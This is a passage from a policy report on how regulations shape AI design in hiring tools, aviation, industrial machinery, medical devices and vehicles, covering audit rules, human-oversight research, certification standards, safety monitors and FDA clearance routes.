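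There is no evidence that developers have redesigned products to leave the tier. This does not rule out an effect, because the duties have not begun and developers rarely publish their reasons for dropping a feature. Companies have, however, tried to change the timetable. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause.

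The EU database may eventually show how many hiring tools claim the exemption. It will be less useful for learning why developers claim it, because the European Parliament and Council removed the summary of the developer's reasons from the public entry. A researcher who sees a new exempt product will not know whether the developer took out a ranking function or only described the product differently.

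### New York City's test of human discretion

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, since July 2023, so there is already some evidence of how employers respond. The law requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or gives them high scores. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

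The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this happens when an employer does one of the following:

- relies only on the tool's score or ranking;
- gives the score more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Suppose an employer chooses among finalists by giving a software score 40 percent of the weight, an interview 30 percent and a written test 30 percent. The law covers the software because its score outweighs every other criterion. If the employer keeps the same software but changes the weights to 35 percent for the score, 35 percent for the interview and 30 percent for the test, the score no longer outweighs the interview. The employer then has no duty to audit the software under the law, unless it uses the software to overrule people.

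The city's rules also favour simpler software. They cover only tools in which a computer has at least partly chosen the inputs or their relative importance, so a scoring formula with weights set entirely by people is not covered.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Some of the other employers may have used no such tool, and some may have decided that their recruiters had enough discretion to put the tool outside the law. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from a violation, so the researchers called the result "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits showed selection rates above a common threshold for suspecting discrimination, perhaps because employers with worse results were less willing to publish.

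In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported similar problems in an audit of the city's enforcement. The city agency responsible for the law had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints, although applicants often don't know that an employer has used a hiring tool, and it had received only two complaints about such tools. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the tools to the city's helpline never reached the right agency.

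This record shows that a test based on human discretion is hard to enforce. It doesn't establish whether Local Law 144 changed the tools, because neither the researchers nor the auditors compared the software before and after the law. Employers also had little reason to demand a new design, since there was so little enforcement.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human supervision is a weak reason to exempt a tool if the people supervising it often miss its mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they often accept bad advice and reject good advice. He also argued that a human reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable and take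 the blame when it fails.

More recent research has found the same weakness in hiring. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) reports an online experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without help from a simulated AI. With no AI, or an unbiased one, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. Professional recruiters with more at stake might be more careful.

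Professional experience does not solve the problem, however. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

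*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging results from a real workplace, a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. Unlike the participants in many experiments, they had information of their own, including what the caller had told them.

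Whether a reviewer helps also depends on how good the software is. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help where people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. As models improve, a reviewer may therefore add less, even if the law still gives an employer credit for having one.

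The recruiter who sees only the five top-ranked nurses can't easily catch the ranker's mistakes. If it wrongly ranks a good applicant sixtieth, the recruiter can overrule it in principle but will never see the application. Showing some low-ranked applications without their scores would make such mistakes easier to catch. This design change would give the recruiter more control, but it would not by itself take the tool out of the EU's high-risk tier. In New York, by contrast, an employer can avoid an audit by adjusting the weights.

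Green proposed that before using a particular algorithm, a public agency should have to produce evidence that people can oversee it. An employer could test this for a hiring tool by inserting known errors into the rankings and counting how many its recruiters corrected.

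## What do predictability requirements do to machine learning in aircraft and machines?

The rules for aircraft and industrial machines are stricter where a failure could do more harm. At the strict end, developers must show in advance how their software will behave. They know how to do this for hand-written code, but not yet for neural networks. Aviation regulators have therefore mostly confined machine learning to models that no longer change and to tasks where a mistake would do limited damage. Developers of aircraft and machines also have a reason to surround a learned model with simple conventional checks.

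### How one test can cover a whole network

Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, the current version of the DO-178 standard. Its strictest level, A, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects. At the upper levels, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the code back to a requirement. They also measure how much of the code their tests have run. Code that no test has run may need another test, or it may do something no requirement calls for.

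Suppose a program shows a warning when a tank holds less than 500 kg of fuel. A test with 800 kg never runs the instruction that shows the warning. Measuring which instructions the tests run reveals this gap, and the developer adds a test with 400 kg.

A neural network, by contrast, multiplies its input by thousands or millions of learned numbers, called weights, and combines the results, running nearly the same instructions whatever the input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage. One photograph of a runway on a clear day would "cover" a runway detector completely, without showing what it does in fog. It is also impossible to trace a particular weight to a requirement.

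An engineer who reads the fuel program can see that it treats 499 kg and 400 kg alike, but nobody can tell from a large network's weights which images it will treat alike. The difficulty isn't randomness, since a trained network that no longer changes gives the same output for the same input.

More testing would not solve this at the highest safety level. Aviation rules require some failures to be "extremely improbable". 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* gives this as less than once in a billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, demonstrating that with 95 percent confidence takes about three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Aviation therefore relies heavily on evidence about how developers designed and checked the software.

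The European regulator, EASA, has proposed a substitute called learning assurance. Developers check the training data and the training process, measure the model's performance on separate data, and estimate how well it will perform in new situations. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA acknowledged that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives did not yet exist at the highest levels. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that similarly found that formal verification, monitoring during operation and architectural limits each satisfy only some certification objectives.

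### What aviation regulators accept

EASA's paper allows supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, at levels C and D, and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D. EASA left reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward, for later. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's initial position as slightly stricter, accepting only models trained offline by supervised learning, and none at levels A or B.

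These limits are guidance, though EASA can apply them in individual certification projects. On 10 November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, for AI that assists people or works under their oversight. According to 120magl, the proposal excludes systems that could fail catastrophically, systems that keep learning in use, and combinations of learned and rule-based AI with a high safety impact. If that summary is complete, the proposal is looser than the 2024 paper in one respect, because it excludes level A systems, whose failure could be catastrophic, but not all level B systems.

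The proposal is not yet law. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, AI that reasons from written knowledge, and systems that operate with no person present. According to a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where failure would be catastrophic. The draft also allows large language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be.

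The US regulator, the FAA, has set fewer general rules and works case by case. It calls locked models "learned" AI and models that keep updating "learning" AI, and it will approve learned AI first. Its 2024 roadmap recommends starting with narrow, less critical uses, such as advice at level D.

European and US engineers are also writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its first version, planned for mid-2026, covers only levels C and D because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B. Uncertainty about approval therefore matters more here than direct cost, since even a developer willing to pay for the most thorough testing has no settled way to get a network approved for the most critical functions.

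In its 2024 paper, EASA wrote that meeting aviation's safety standards "pushes certain applicants" towards knowledge-based AI, which draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have encoded. Such direct evidence that safety requirements affect architecture is rare. EASA named no applicants and gave no numbers, and it added that most of the proposals it receives still use learning. But EASA discusses designs with developers before they become public, so its observation is better evidence than reasoning from incentives alone.

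### A network that suggests cruising altitudes

Collins Aerospace, a US avionics maker, followed the approach the FAA recommends. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. The conventional algorithm needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, write that the function was deliberately chosen for a low-criticality trial. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and a bad one would normally waste fuel rather than endanger the aircraft. That put the function at level D, where DO-178C does not require developers to measure code coverage.

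Collins began by sending the FAA a paper describing the network, its intended operating conditions, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper. The network was a small part of a larger system, but this did not reduce the usual assurance requirements.

The case shows that the rules influenced where a company first used machine learning. It is weaker evidence that they influenced the network's design, because Collins had a technical reason to make the network compact. Aircraft computers have limited capacity, and Collins replaced the old algorithm to save computation. The approval doesn't show that the same evidence would be enough for a network that steers the aircraft.

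Other early projects have a similar role. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European approvals to go to systems that warn pilots about running off the end of a runway, followed by systems that detect other traffic. A pilot can ignore a false warning, but a failure to warn could be serious if the crew has come to depend on the system. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) cautioned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

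### What IEC 61508 discourages

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as stopping a factory press when someone reaches into it. It has four safety integrity levels. For a function in frequent or continuous use, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and level 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

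The 2010 edition's entry on AI covers only fault correction, though people often summarise it as advising against AI above level 1. The entry, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", is in Part 3 of the standard, in a table of techniques for software architecture. The table makes no recommendation about the technique at level 1 and marks it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. Part 7 describes it as using AI to forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance. The table has no entry for a network that detects hands in a camera image, which is a different task.

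A developer can still use the technique for fault correction, where it is "not recommended", but must explain why and agree the reasons with the safety assessor.

The narrower reading of the table is of limited help to developers, because much of Part 3 assumes, as DO-178C does, that people have specified the software's behaviour, divided it into modules and reviewed the code. A developer who wants to use a neural network in a level 2 safety function still has to persuade an assessor that other evidence is as good. So although the familiar summary misreads the table, it is roughly right about how hard this is in practice.

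The third edition of IEC 61508 cannot solve this problem just by deleting the old entry. ISO and IEC address learned components in separate documents. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards in full to the first class. They need additional methods for the second, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. The report also considers how a system uses AI, from making safety decisions to performing a task separated enough that it cannot interfere with the safety function.

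A further document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this approach into requirements, with guidance and worked examples. It would give developers of learned safety functions more definite rules to follow. Modular systems would keep an advantage, because a developer who keeps the network out of the safety function has much less to prove about the network.

### Safety components that keep learning

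The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, always requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". But a manufacturer can do its own assessment of a conventional device that detects people near a machine if it follows the official European standards.

A company that makes sensors for stopping a saw could use a conventional light barrier, which stops the blade when anything interrupts a beam, or a camera with a model that keeps learning to tell hands from wood. The camera needs an outside assessment that the light barrier may not need, but it might still be worth the trouble because it would not stop the saw for every plank.

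The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that the company trains in advance and then freezes. If it does not, freezing a model removes the automatic outside assessment, and the rule strongly favours frozen models. If learning during development counts as self-evolving, freezing the model does not remove the assessment under this provision.

If a machine has self-evolving behaviour or works with some autonomy, its control system must also keep it from acting beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. A company could try to train a model to respect those limits, but it would have trouble proving that the model always will. An architecture that enforces them with separate conventional software is easier to verify.

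### A robot arm with a safety monitor

A safety monitor, also called a safety cage, is a simple, separately verified component that checks a learned component's behavior and can override it. ECSS's *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024), written for European space projects, divides a system's states into safe, warning and catastrophic. The monitor has to act in the warning states, before the system reaches a catastrophic one.

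For example, a learned model might control a robot arm that packs groceries beside human workers, using camera images of a bin to choose what to pick up and how to move it. The monitor uses only the arm's position and speed, measured by sensors in the joints, and the distance to the nearest person, measured by a laser scanner.

The monitor's main rule follows from how long the arm takes to stop. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, the monitor needs 0.1 seconds to react and the brakes need another 0.3 seconds to stop the arm. A person walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in that time. The arm moves 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while it slows. The monitor must therefore start to act when the person is at least 0.89 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error.

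At a quarter of the speed, with the same brakes, the distance falls to about 0.31 metres. The monitor can therefore slow the arm when someone approaches and stop it only if they come closer. The monitor's code needs only a few comparisons and a little arithmetic, so engineers can trace each line to a requirement and test it in the ordinary way, however complicated the company makes the network.

The monitor is only as good as its list of hazards, though, and some hazards are hard to put into such a list.

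| Hazard | Can the monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The arm reaches outside its work area | Yes, the joint sensors show its position |
| The arm moves too fast near a worker | Yes, if the scanner detects the worker |
| The arm presses too hard on something | Yes, if it has a force sensor and a limit |
| The arm packs a leaking bottle of bleach with food | No, position, speed and force can all be normal |
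| The arm stacks jars so that they fall on someone later | Not unless someone has described an unsafe stack in terms the sensors can measure |

To prevent the last two, the company would have to make the monitor able to recognize bottles and stacks. That would probably require another learned model, which brings back the original problem. The company could instead ban bleach from the bin, which would make the system safer but less useful.

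Monitors therefore work best when the learned component chooses actions and a simple sensor can tell whether an action is dangerous. They help much less when the learned component must recognise the danger itself. If a camera must distinguish a hand from a piece of wood in front of a saw, a simple monitor has no independent way to detect a mistake. The company can add a light barrier that stops the saw for both, but it loses most of the benefit of the camera. Bezzecchi and colleagues list seeing in poor visibility as one of the main reasons to want machine learning in aircraft, and simple checks are hardest to write for this kind of task.

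### Why monitors are harder to use in aircraft

A robot arm can usually stop safely, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so its monitor must hand control from the network to something else that can fly it, such as a conventional autopilot. The developer has to build and certify that controller as well, which adds to the cost and makes the network harder to justify. Sometimes the network is still worth including because it saves fuel or handles routine conditions better, while the conventional controller is adequate for emergencies.

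A conventional monitor also reduces the regulatory burden less in aircraft than in a factory. If a monitor performs the whole safety function of the robot cell, the company can often treat the packing model as outside that function and avoid proving the model's integrity. In conventional avionics, a well-assured independent check can similarly lower the assurance level that the component beside it needs. But EASA's 2024 paper allows no such reduction for items within a machine-learning component. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that the network must meet its assigned level in full, even as part of a larger system.

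EASA has reason to be cautious, because a monitor can miss a hazard its designers did not foresee. But the restriction weakens a developer's financial incentive to add a monitor. EASA still expects additional safety measures when a developer cannot fully explain how a network works, so a monitor may help win approval even if it doesn't make the network cheaper to certify.

### What happened in 104 hours of simulated flight

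*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh, Seshia and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of architecture on a surveillance drone. It paired uncertified high-performance controllers with slower controllers that developers could verify. A decision module monitored the drone and switched to the verified controller when a collision became possible. The framework is meant for any component that developers cannot certify, including learned ones.

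In 104 hours of simulation, the drone flew about 1,500 km between randomly chosen points. The verified controllers took over and averted a potential failure 109 times. The uncertified controllers flew the drone more than 96 percent of the time, so the protection reduced performance only slightly.

The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the decision module had ordered the switch to the verified controller, but the computer did not run that controller soon enough for the drone to recover. If the crashes are separate from the 109 successes, roughly one takeover in four came too late. The researchers thought an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent such crashes.

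They had proved mathematically that the design would keep the drone safe, provided the switch happened on time. A regulator who counts a monitor as a safeguard therefore needs evidence about both its logic and the computer it runs on. In the robot cell, another 0.2 seconds of delay would add 0.52 metres to the distance at which the monitor must act.

The simulation also favoured the monitor, because the obstacles did not move and the system had their locations in advance. On a real flight, the drone might have to recognise a crane that was not there the day before. If it used a learned model for that, the model's mistakes would carry over to the monitor.

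## Why are most authorised medical AI devices narrow and locked?

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has authorised many more AI products than aviation regulators have. Most of the FDA-authorised products do one job, such as flagging scans that may show bleeding in the brain, and their models stay locked until the maker releases a new version. The FDA's approval process encourages narrow uses and locked models, but it restricts a device's uses more than the type of model it contains. Some makers have recently won clearance for narrow devices built on much more general models.

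### Comparing a new device with an old one

Most medical AI devices are in Class II, the FDA's middle risk class, and reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires showing substantial equivalence to an earlier device, called the predicate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and tested performance. It then clears the new device for the uses stated in the application. A moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate has to take the De Novo route, and a Class III device needs full premarket approval.

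The FDA had authorised 1,614 AI devices by September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. None used generative AI.

A maker that can find a predicate usually gets an answer sooner. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) studied 168 devices from 2024 and found a median review time of 151 days for 510(k) and 372 days for De Novo. The gap may exist partly because novel devices are harder to assess, but it still gives makers a reason to build devices similar to ones the FDA has already cleared. Stern found a longer wait for the first high-risk device in a category, which gave makers a similar reason.

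The resemblance doesn't have to be close, though. Of the 141 different predicates in the 2024 sample, 50 were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. A maker can compare a neural network with conventional software if both do a similar job and the network performs well enough in tests.

### Each use needs its own test

Aidoc, an Israeli company, makes software that checks CT scans for emergencies. In January 2026 the FDA cleared one of its tools for 11 acute findings, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and injury to the spleen. The FDA's clearance documents (2026) show that Aidoc tested each finding separately on 280 scans, about half of which showed the condition. Aidoc used some scans for several findings, so it needed 1,769 scans instead of 3,080.

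Combining the findings reduced the work, but the work still grows with the number of conditions on the list. At the same ratio, a model that could recognise 100 conditions would need about 16,000 test scans, with radiologists establishing the right answer for each. The maker might struggle to find 140 confirmed cases of a rare condition, and it can avoid the problem by leaving that condition off the list, even if its model can detect it.

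### General models inside narrow devices

Aidoc's tool runs on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Aidoc adapted its model to the 11 findings and then locked it. The tool can only flag a scan and show a low-quality preview. Radiologists still read every scan in the usual way, and the tool never moves a scan down the queue. In hospitals, Aidoc combines the 11 findings with three that the FDA cleared earlier, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026).

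Two months earlier, the FDA had cleared a similar tool from a Boston company, a2z Radiology AI, for seven findings on scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage* reproduces the clearance documents, which show that the predicate device was designed to detect bleeding in the brain. The founders call their tool a "generalist system", but the documents mention only deep learning and do not establish that it uses a foundation model.

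*Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (Shrestha, 2025) calls this arrangement a "constrained shell" around a "generalist core". Shrestha, writing for Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, recommends starting with triage. A triage tool changes when a radiologist looks at a scan but not what the radiologist sees, so its maker can often test the software alone, without studying how it affects doctors' readings. This gives developers a reason to limit what a general model does, but not to build a smaller model.

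Aidoc's other clearances also suggest that changing the model is easier than adding uses. It had already moved two of its single-finding tools to the foundation model:

| Aidoc clearance | What changed | Days to clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Rib fractures, December 2024 | New model, nearly the same use | 26 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery), May 2025 | New model, nearly the same use | 24 |
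| 11 findings, January 2026 | New uses | 112 |

The first two figures come from the dates on the FDA's letters for the rib-fracture and aortic-dissection tools, and the third from *K252970 BriefCase-Triage*. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* lists the aortic-dissection clearance as a "Special" 510(k), a shorter review for changes to a maker's own device. Even the longest of the three reviews took less time than the median 510(k) review in the 2024 sample, so the foundation model does not seem to have slowed Aidoc down, though three clearances from one experienced company are not much evidence.

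### What makers call their models

The FDA's public records don't reliably show how many devices contain foundation models. In *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), Innolitics found that only two public 510(k) summaries used the term "foundation model", both for Aidoc tools. It listed 12 other devices that it thought used such models or related architectures, and concluded that makers often call a new architecture "deep learning" to make their device look more like its predicate.

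Aidoc's filings support part of this, since each described the new device in a way that made it look like its predicate. In the aortic-dissection summary, the company described both the new tool and the older version as an "artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images" and called them "identical in most aspects". Seven months later, Aidoc used the aortic-dissection tool as the predicate for its 11-finding device, and this time it described both as fine-tuned from a foundation model.

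Aidoc used the same generic wording in the public summary for its rib-fracture tool, but in its announcement it presented the tool as a new version built on its foundation model.

These filings do not show that Aidoc misled the FDA. The company also wrote that the old and new tools differed mostly in training and performance, which is a fair description if it had added a stage of pre-training. The FDA's reviewers may also have known more than the public documents show. The rules for triage software require a detailed description of the algorithms, and Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the agency does not publish most of each application.

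The rest of Innolitics' list is less convincing. It includes a prostate-cancer tool that Innolitics itself says runs on an older architecture. For several other devices, Innolitics relied on general publicity about the manufacturer's research. It also suggested that companies have another motive for vague wording, to keep information from competitors.

Filings often describe the AI vaguely. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues reviewed 1,016 devices in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* and found that 28.6 percent of the filings used only basic AI terms and another 15.6 percent gave no detail about the AI. Many of those devices probably contain ordinary models.

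So the evidence is good that two Aidoc tools were given generic labels, but weaker that this is a wider habit. As with Boeing's description of MCAS, the approval process may have influenced what Aidoc called its design more than the design itself. On its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* page, the FDA has encouraged makers to include more information in their summaries so that the agency can identify devices that use large language models.

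### Agreeing on updates in advance

The FDA assesses a device as it is at review and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that later retrains the model may have to submit a new 510(k). This favours locked models, even though a locked model can become less accurate as patients and scanners change.

In 2022 Congress authorised a partial remedy, the predetermined change control plan. In its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks makers to describe their intended changes, how they will develop and test them, and the possible effects. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission.

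The plan for a2z's tool, for example, lets the company change the training data, the way the software prepares images, and even parts of the neural network's architecture without asking the FDA again, as long as the changes stay within set limits. The company has to test each new version against fixed standards and lock it before release, so the model cannot keep learning in hospitals. Because the plan covers only the seven original findings, the company would probably need a new clearance to add an eighth.

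Few devices have such plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. Almarie and colleagues found them for 28 of their 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7 percent.

The samples account for some of this difference. Dabek's group included 2023, but the FDA did not authorise the first plan in its sample until the third quarter of that year. Its 794 devices are also close to a full count, since Mesko's yearly totals for the same period add up to 795. Almarie and colleagues used a May 2025 copy of the FDA's list, which was missing many devices from late 2024. Mesko now counts 235 devices for 2024.

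But the missing devices cannot explain the whole difference. Even if none of them had a plan, the share for 2024 would be 28 out of 235, or about 12 percent. That would leave only 15 of Dabek's 43 plans for the roughly 560 devices of 2023 and 2025. Uptake would then have risen sharply in 2024 and fallen just after the FDA issued its final guidance that December. The two groups probably counted differently. Almarie and colleagues looked for plans in the public summaries, while Dabek's group used the agency's databases to count plans that the FDA had authorised.

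On either count, most makers have no plan. Dabek and colleagues attribute this to barriers that nobody has yet identified. Ordinary updates may already be easy enough. A company that can get a retrained model cleared in 24 days, as Aidoc did, gains little from planning its future changes.

### Software that a clinician can check

Some medical software needs no clearance at all. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, describe the four conditions such software must meet:

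- it does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it supports a health professional's decisions about a patient's care;
- it gives the professional enough information about the basis of a recommendation to review it independently, without relying mainly on the software.

A program that suggests a drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function, and shows the published formula, could qualify, but one that checks scans for tumours could not, however clearly it explained its results.

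The fourth condition gives makers a reason to choose designs that are easy to inspect. Suppose a neural network predicts the right dose slightly better than the formula, but the maker can't explain the network's predictions to a doctor. The maker might choose the formula to avoid the cost of clearance. It is hard to know whether makers have done this, because the FDA has no clearance records for exempt software.

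In January 2026 the agency's new guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), made the exemption easier to use. Gonzalez and Newberger report that makers can now describe the basis of a recommendation in more general terms, for instance by summarising the logic or methods. This helps companies with complex algorithms, so it probably weakens the incentive to choose simple ones.

The FDA also decided not to enforce its device rules against some software that fails the third condition. One example is software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Another is a score that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A score that predicts an event within the next 24 hours still needs FDA review. Makers of products under this "enforcement discretion" do not have to apply for review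 or register their device (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). But the agency could change the policy, so designing a product around it is risky.

The exemption also means that the 1,614 authorised devices are not a fair sample of medical AI, because it is open to some software that works with text or routine measurements but not to image-reading software. Hospitals may use general language models for many tasks without any of them appearing on the list.

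### Proposals for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, even if another company had built the foundation model. The model's developer could voluntarily file information with the FDA, which device makers could refer to with permission. This would save some repeated paperwork, but every maker would still have to test its own product.

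The FDA also asked how device makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates to a foundation model. The simplest way would be a contract that keeps the device on one fixed version. If the FDA came to expect such control, locked models could become the norm for generative devices too.

The agency also asked in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitored it closely afterwards. This could help more open-ended products, because their makers would not have to test every possible conversation in advance. These are only ideas for comment, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

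### Data, technology and payment

Most authorised devices would probably have been narrow even under different rules, because for a long time developers had little else to offer. Innolitics notes that a model trained to find a collapsed lung could not find a rib fracture unless developers retrained it from scratch. The FDA had authorised about 1,100 of its 1,614 AI devices by the end of 2024, according to Mesko's yearly totals. Aidoc did not receive the first clearance it attributes to its foundation model until that December.

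Foundation models have since reduced the amount of labelled data needed for each new task. Shryock (2025) reports in *Aidoc secures FDA clearance for AI-powered rib fracture detection* that they can cut development from years to weeks. Aidoc then went from one finding per device to 11 under the same 510(k) route, which suggests that technical limits explain much of the earlier preference for single-finding tools. The route still affects broader tools because makers must name and test every finding.

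A shortage of labelled data helps explain why some fields have few or no authorised devices. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a study of 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of them, pathology for nine and psychiatry for none. The 510(k) route is open to all these fields, so it alone cannot explain the difference. Radiology departments have large archives of digital scans, many with a specialist's written report that developers can use to label them. An early lead in data can also become a regulatory advantage, because each cleared device is a possible predicate for the next.

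The same study found that about two thirds of the 740 companies had only one authorised device. A small company may build a narrow product because it can't afford a broader one, whatever the FDA requires.

The way insurers pay may also favour narrow tools. US insurers generally pay for specific services, such as an automated check of retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. A company selling that service can tell a clinic how much the clinic will earn from each use, which is harder to do when selling a model that helps a little with many tasks. This explanation fits eye screening better than triage, because hospitals often pay for triage software from their own budgets and may prefer one product that covers many conditions.

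Makers also have reasons of their own to lock a model. A model that learns in use needs a steady supply of confirmed diagnoses, which a busy hospital may not provide quickly enough. If each hospital's copy learned from different patients, the maker would also have to check the accuracy of every copy. The low uptake of change control plans suggests that the burden of FDA review is not the only reason makers avoid frequent updates. It is much weaker evidence about why they avoid continuous learning, which a2z's plan, for example, does not allow.

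## Do vehicle safety rules favour modular or end-to-end driving systems?

The new UN rules for automated driving do not name a preferred architecture. The older engineering standards for car components are easier to apply to a modular system, and they favour developers who add a separate check to a learned driving system. But a maker's duties depend most on whether a person has to watch the road. If the human driver remains responsible, the new UN rules do not apply, whichever architecture the maker uses.

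### From separate stages to one network

A modular driving system usually has three main stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead moving at 5 metres per second. Prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path for the car. An end-to-end system uses one network to turn sensor data into steering and braking commands. The network may represent the cyclist in its internal numbers, but engineers have no list of objects to check.

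The modular design can lose information between stages. If the perception module outputs only a cyclist's position and speed, the planner can't take into account that she looked over her shoulder, as people do before turning. An end-to-end network can learn to use such clues if its training data contain enough examples.

Some systems combine the two designs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, used to rely on many specialised models, including separate ones for pedestrians and traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that approach "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. The company now trains the connected parts together, so training can use errors in the final path to correct the perception part too. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the system still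 produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts, which other software can check.

### What the component standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers hazards caused by faults, such as a short circuit or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could avoid the harm. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest. The engineers then divide the safety requirements among the car's components.

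This procedure suits a modular system. Engineers can require the perception stage to report a pedestrian within a certain distance and time, and test whether it does. An end-to-end system has no such report to test, so engineers have to write the requirement for the car's path instead.

A car can also be dangerous when nothing is broken, for example when low sun blinds a working camera. Under ISO 21448, which covers these cases, developers look for conditions that cause the system to make errors and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can do this for an end-to-end system by testing the whole car, though finding the cause of an error will be harder than in a modular system. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on machine learning, including training data and the evidence that a model is safe enough.

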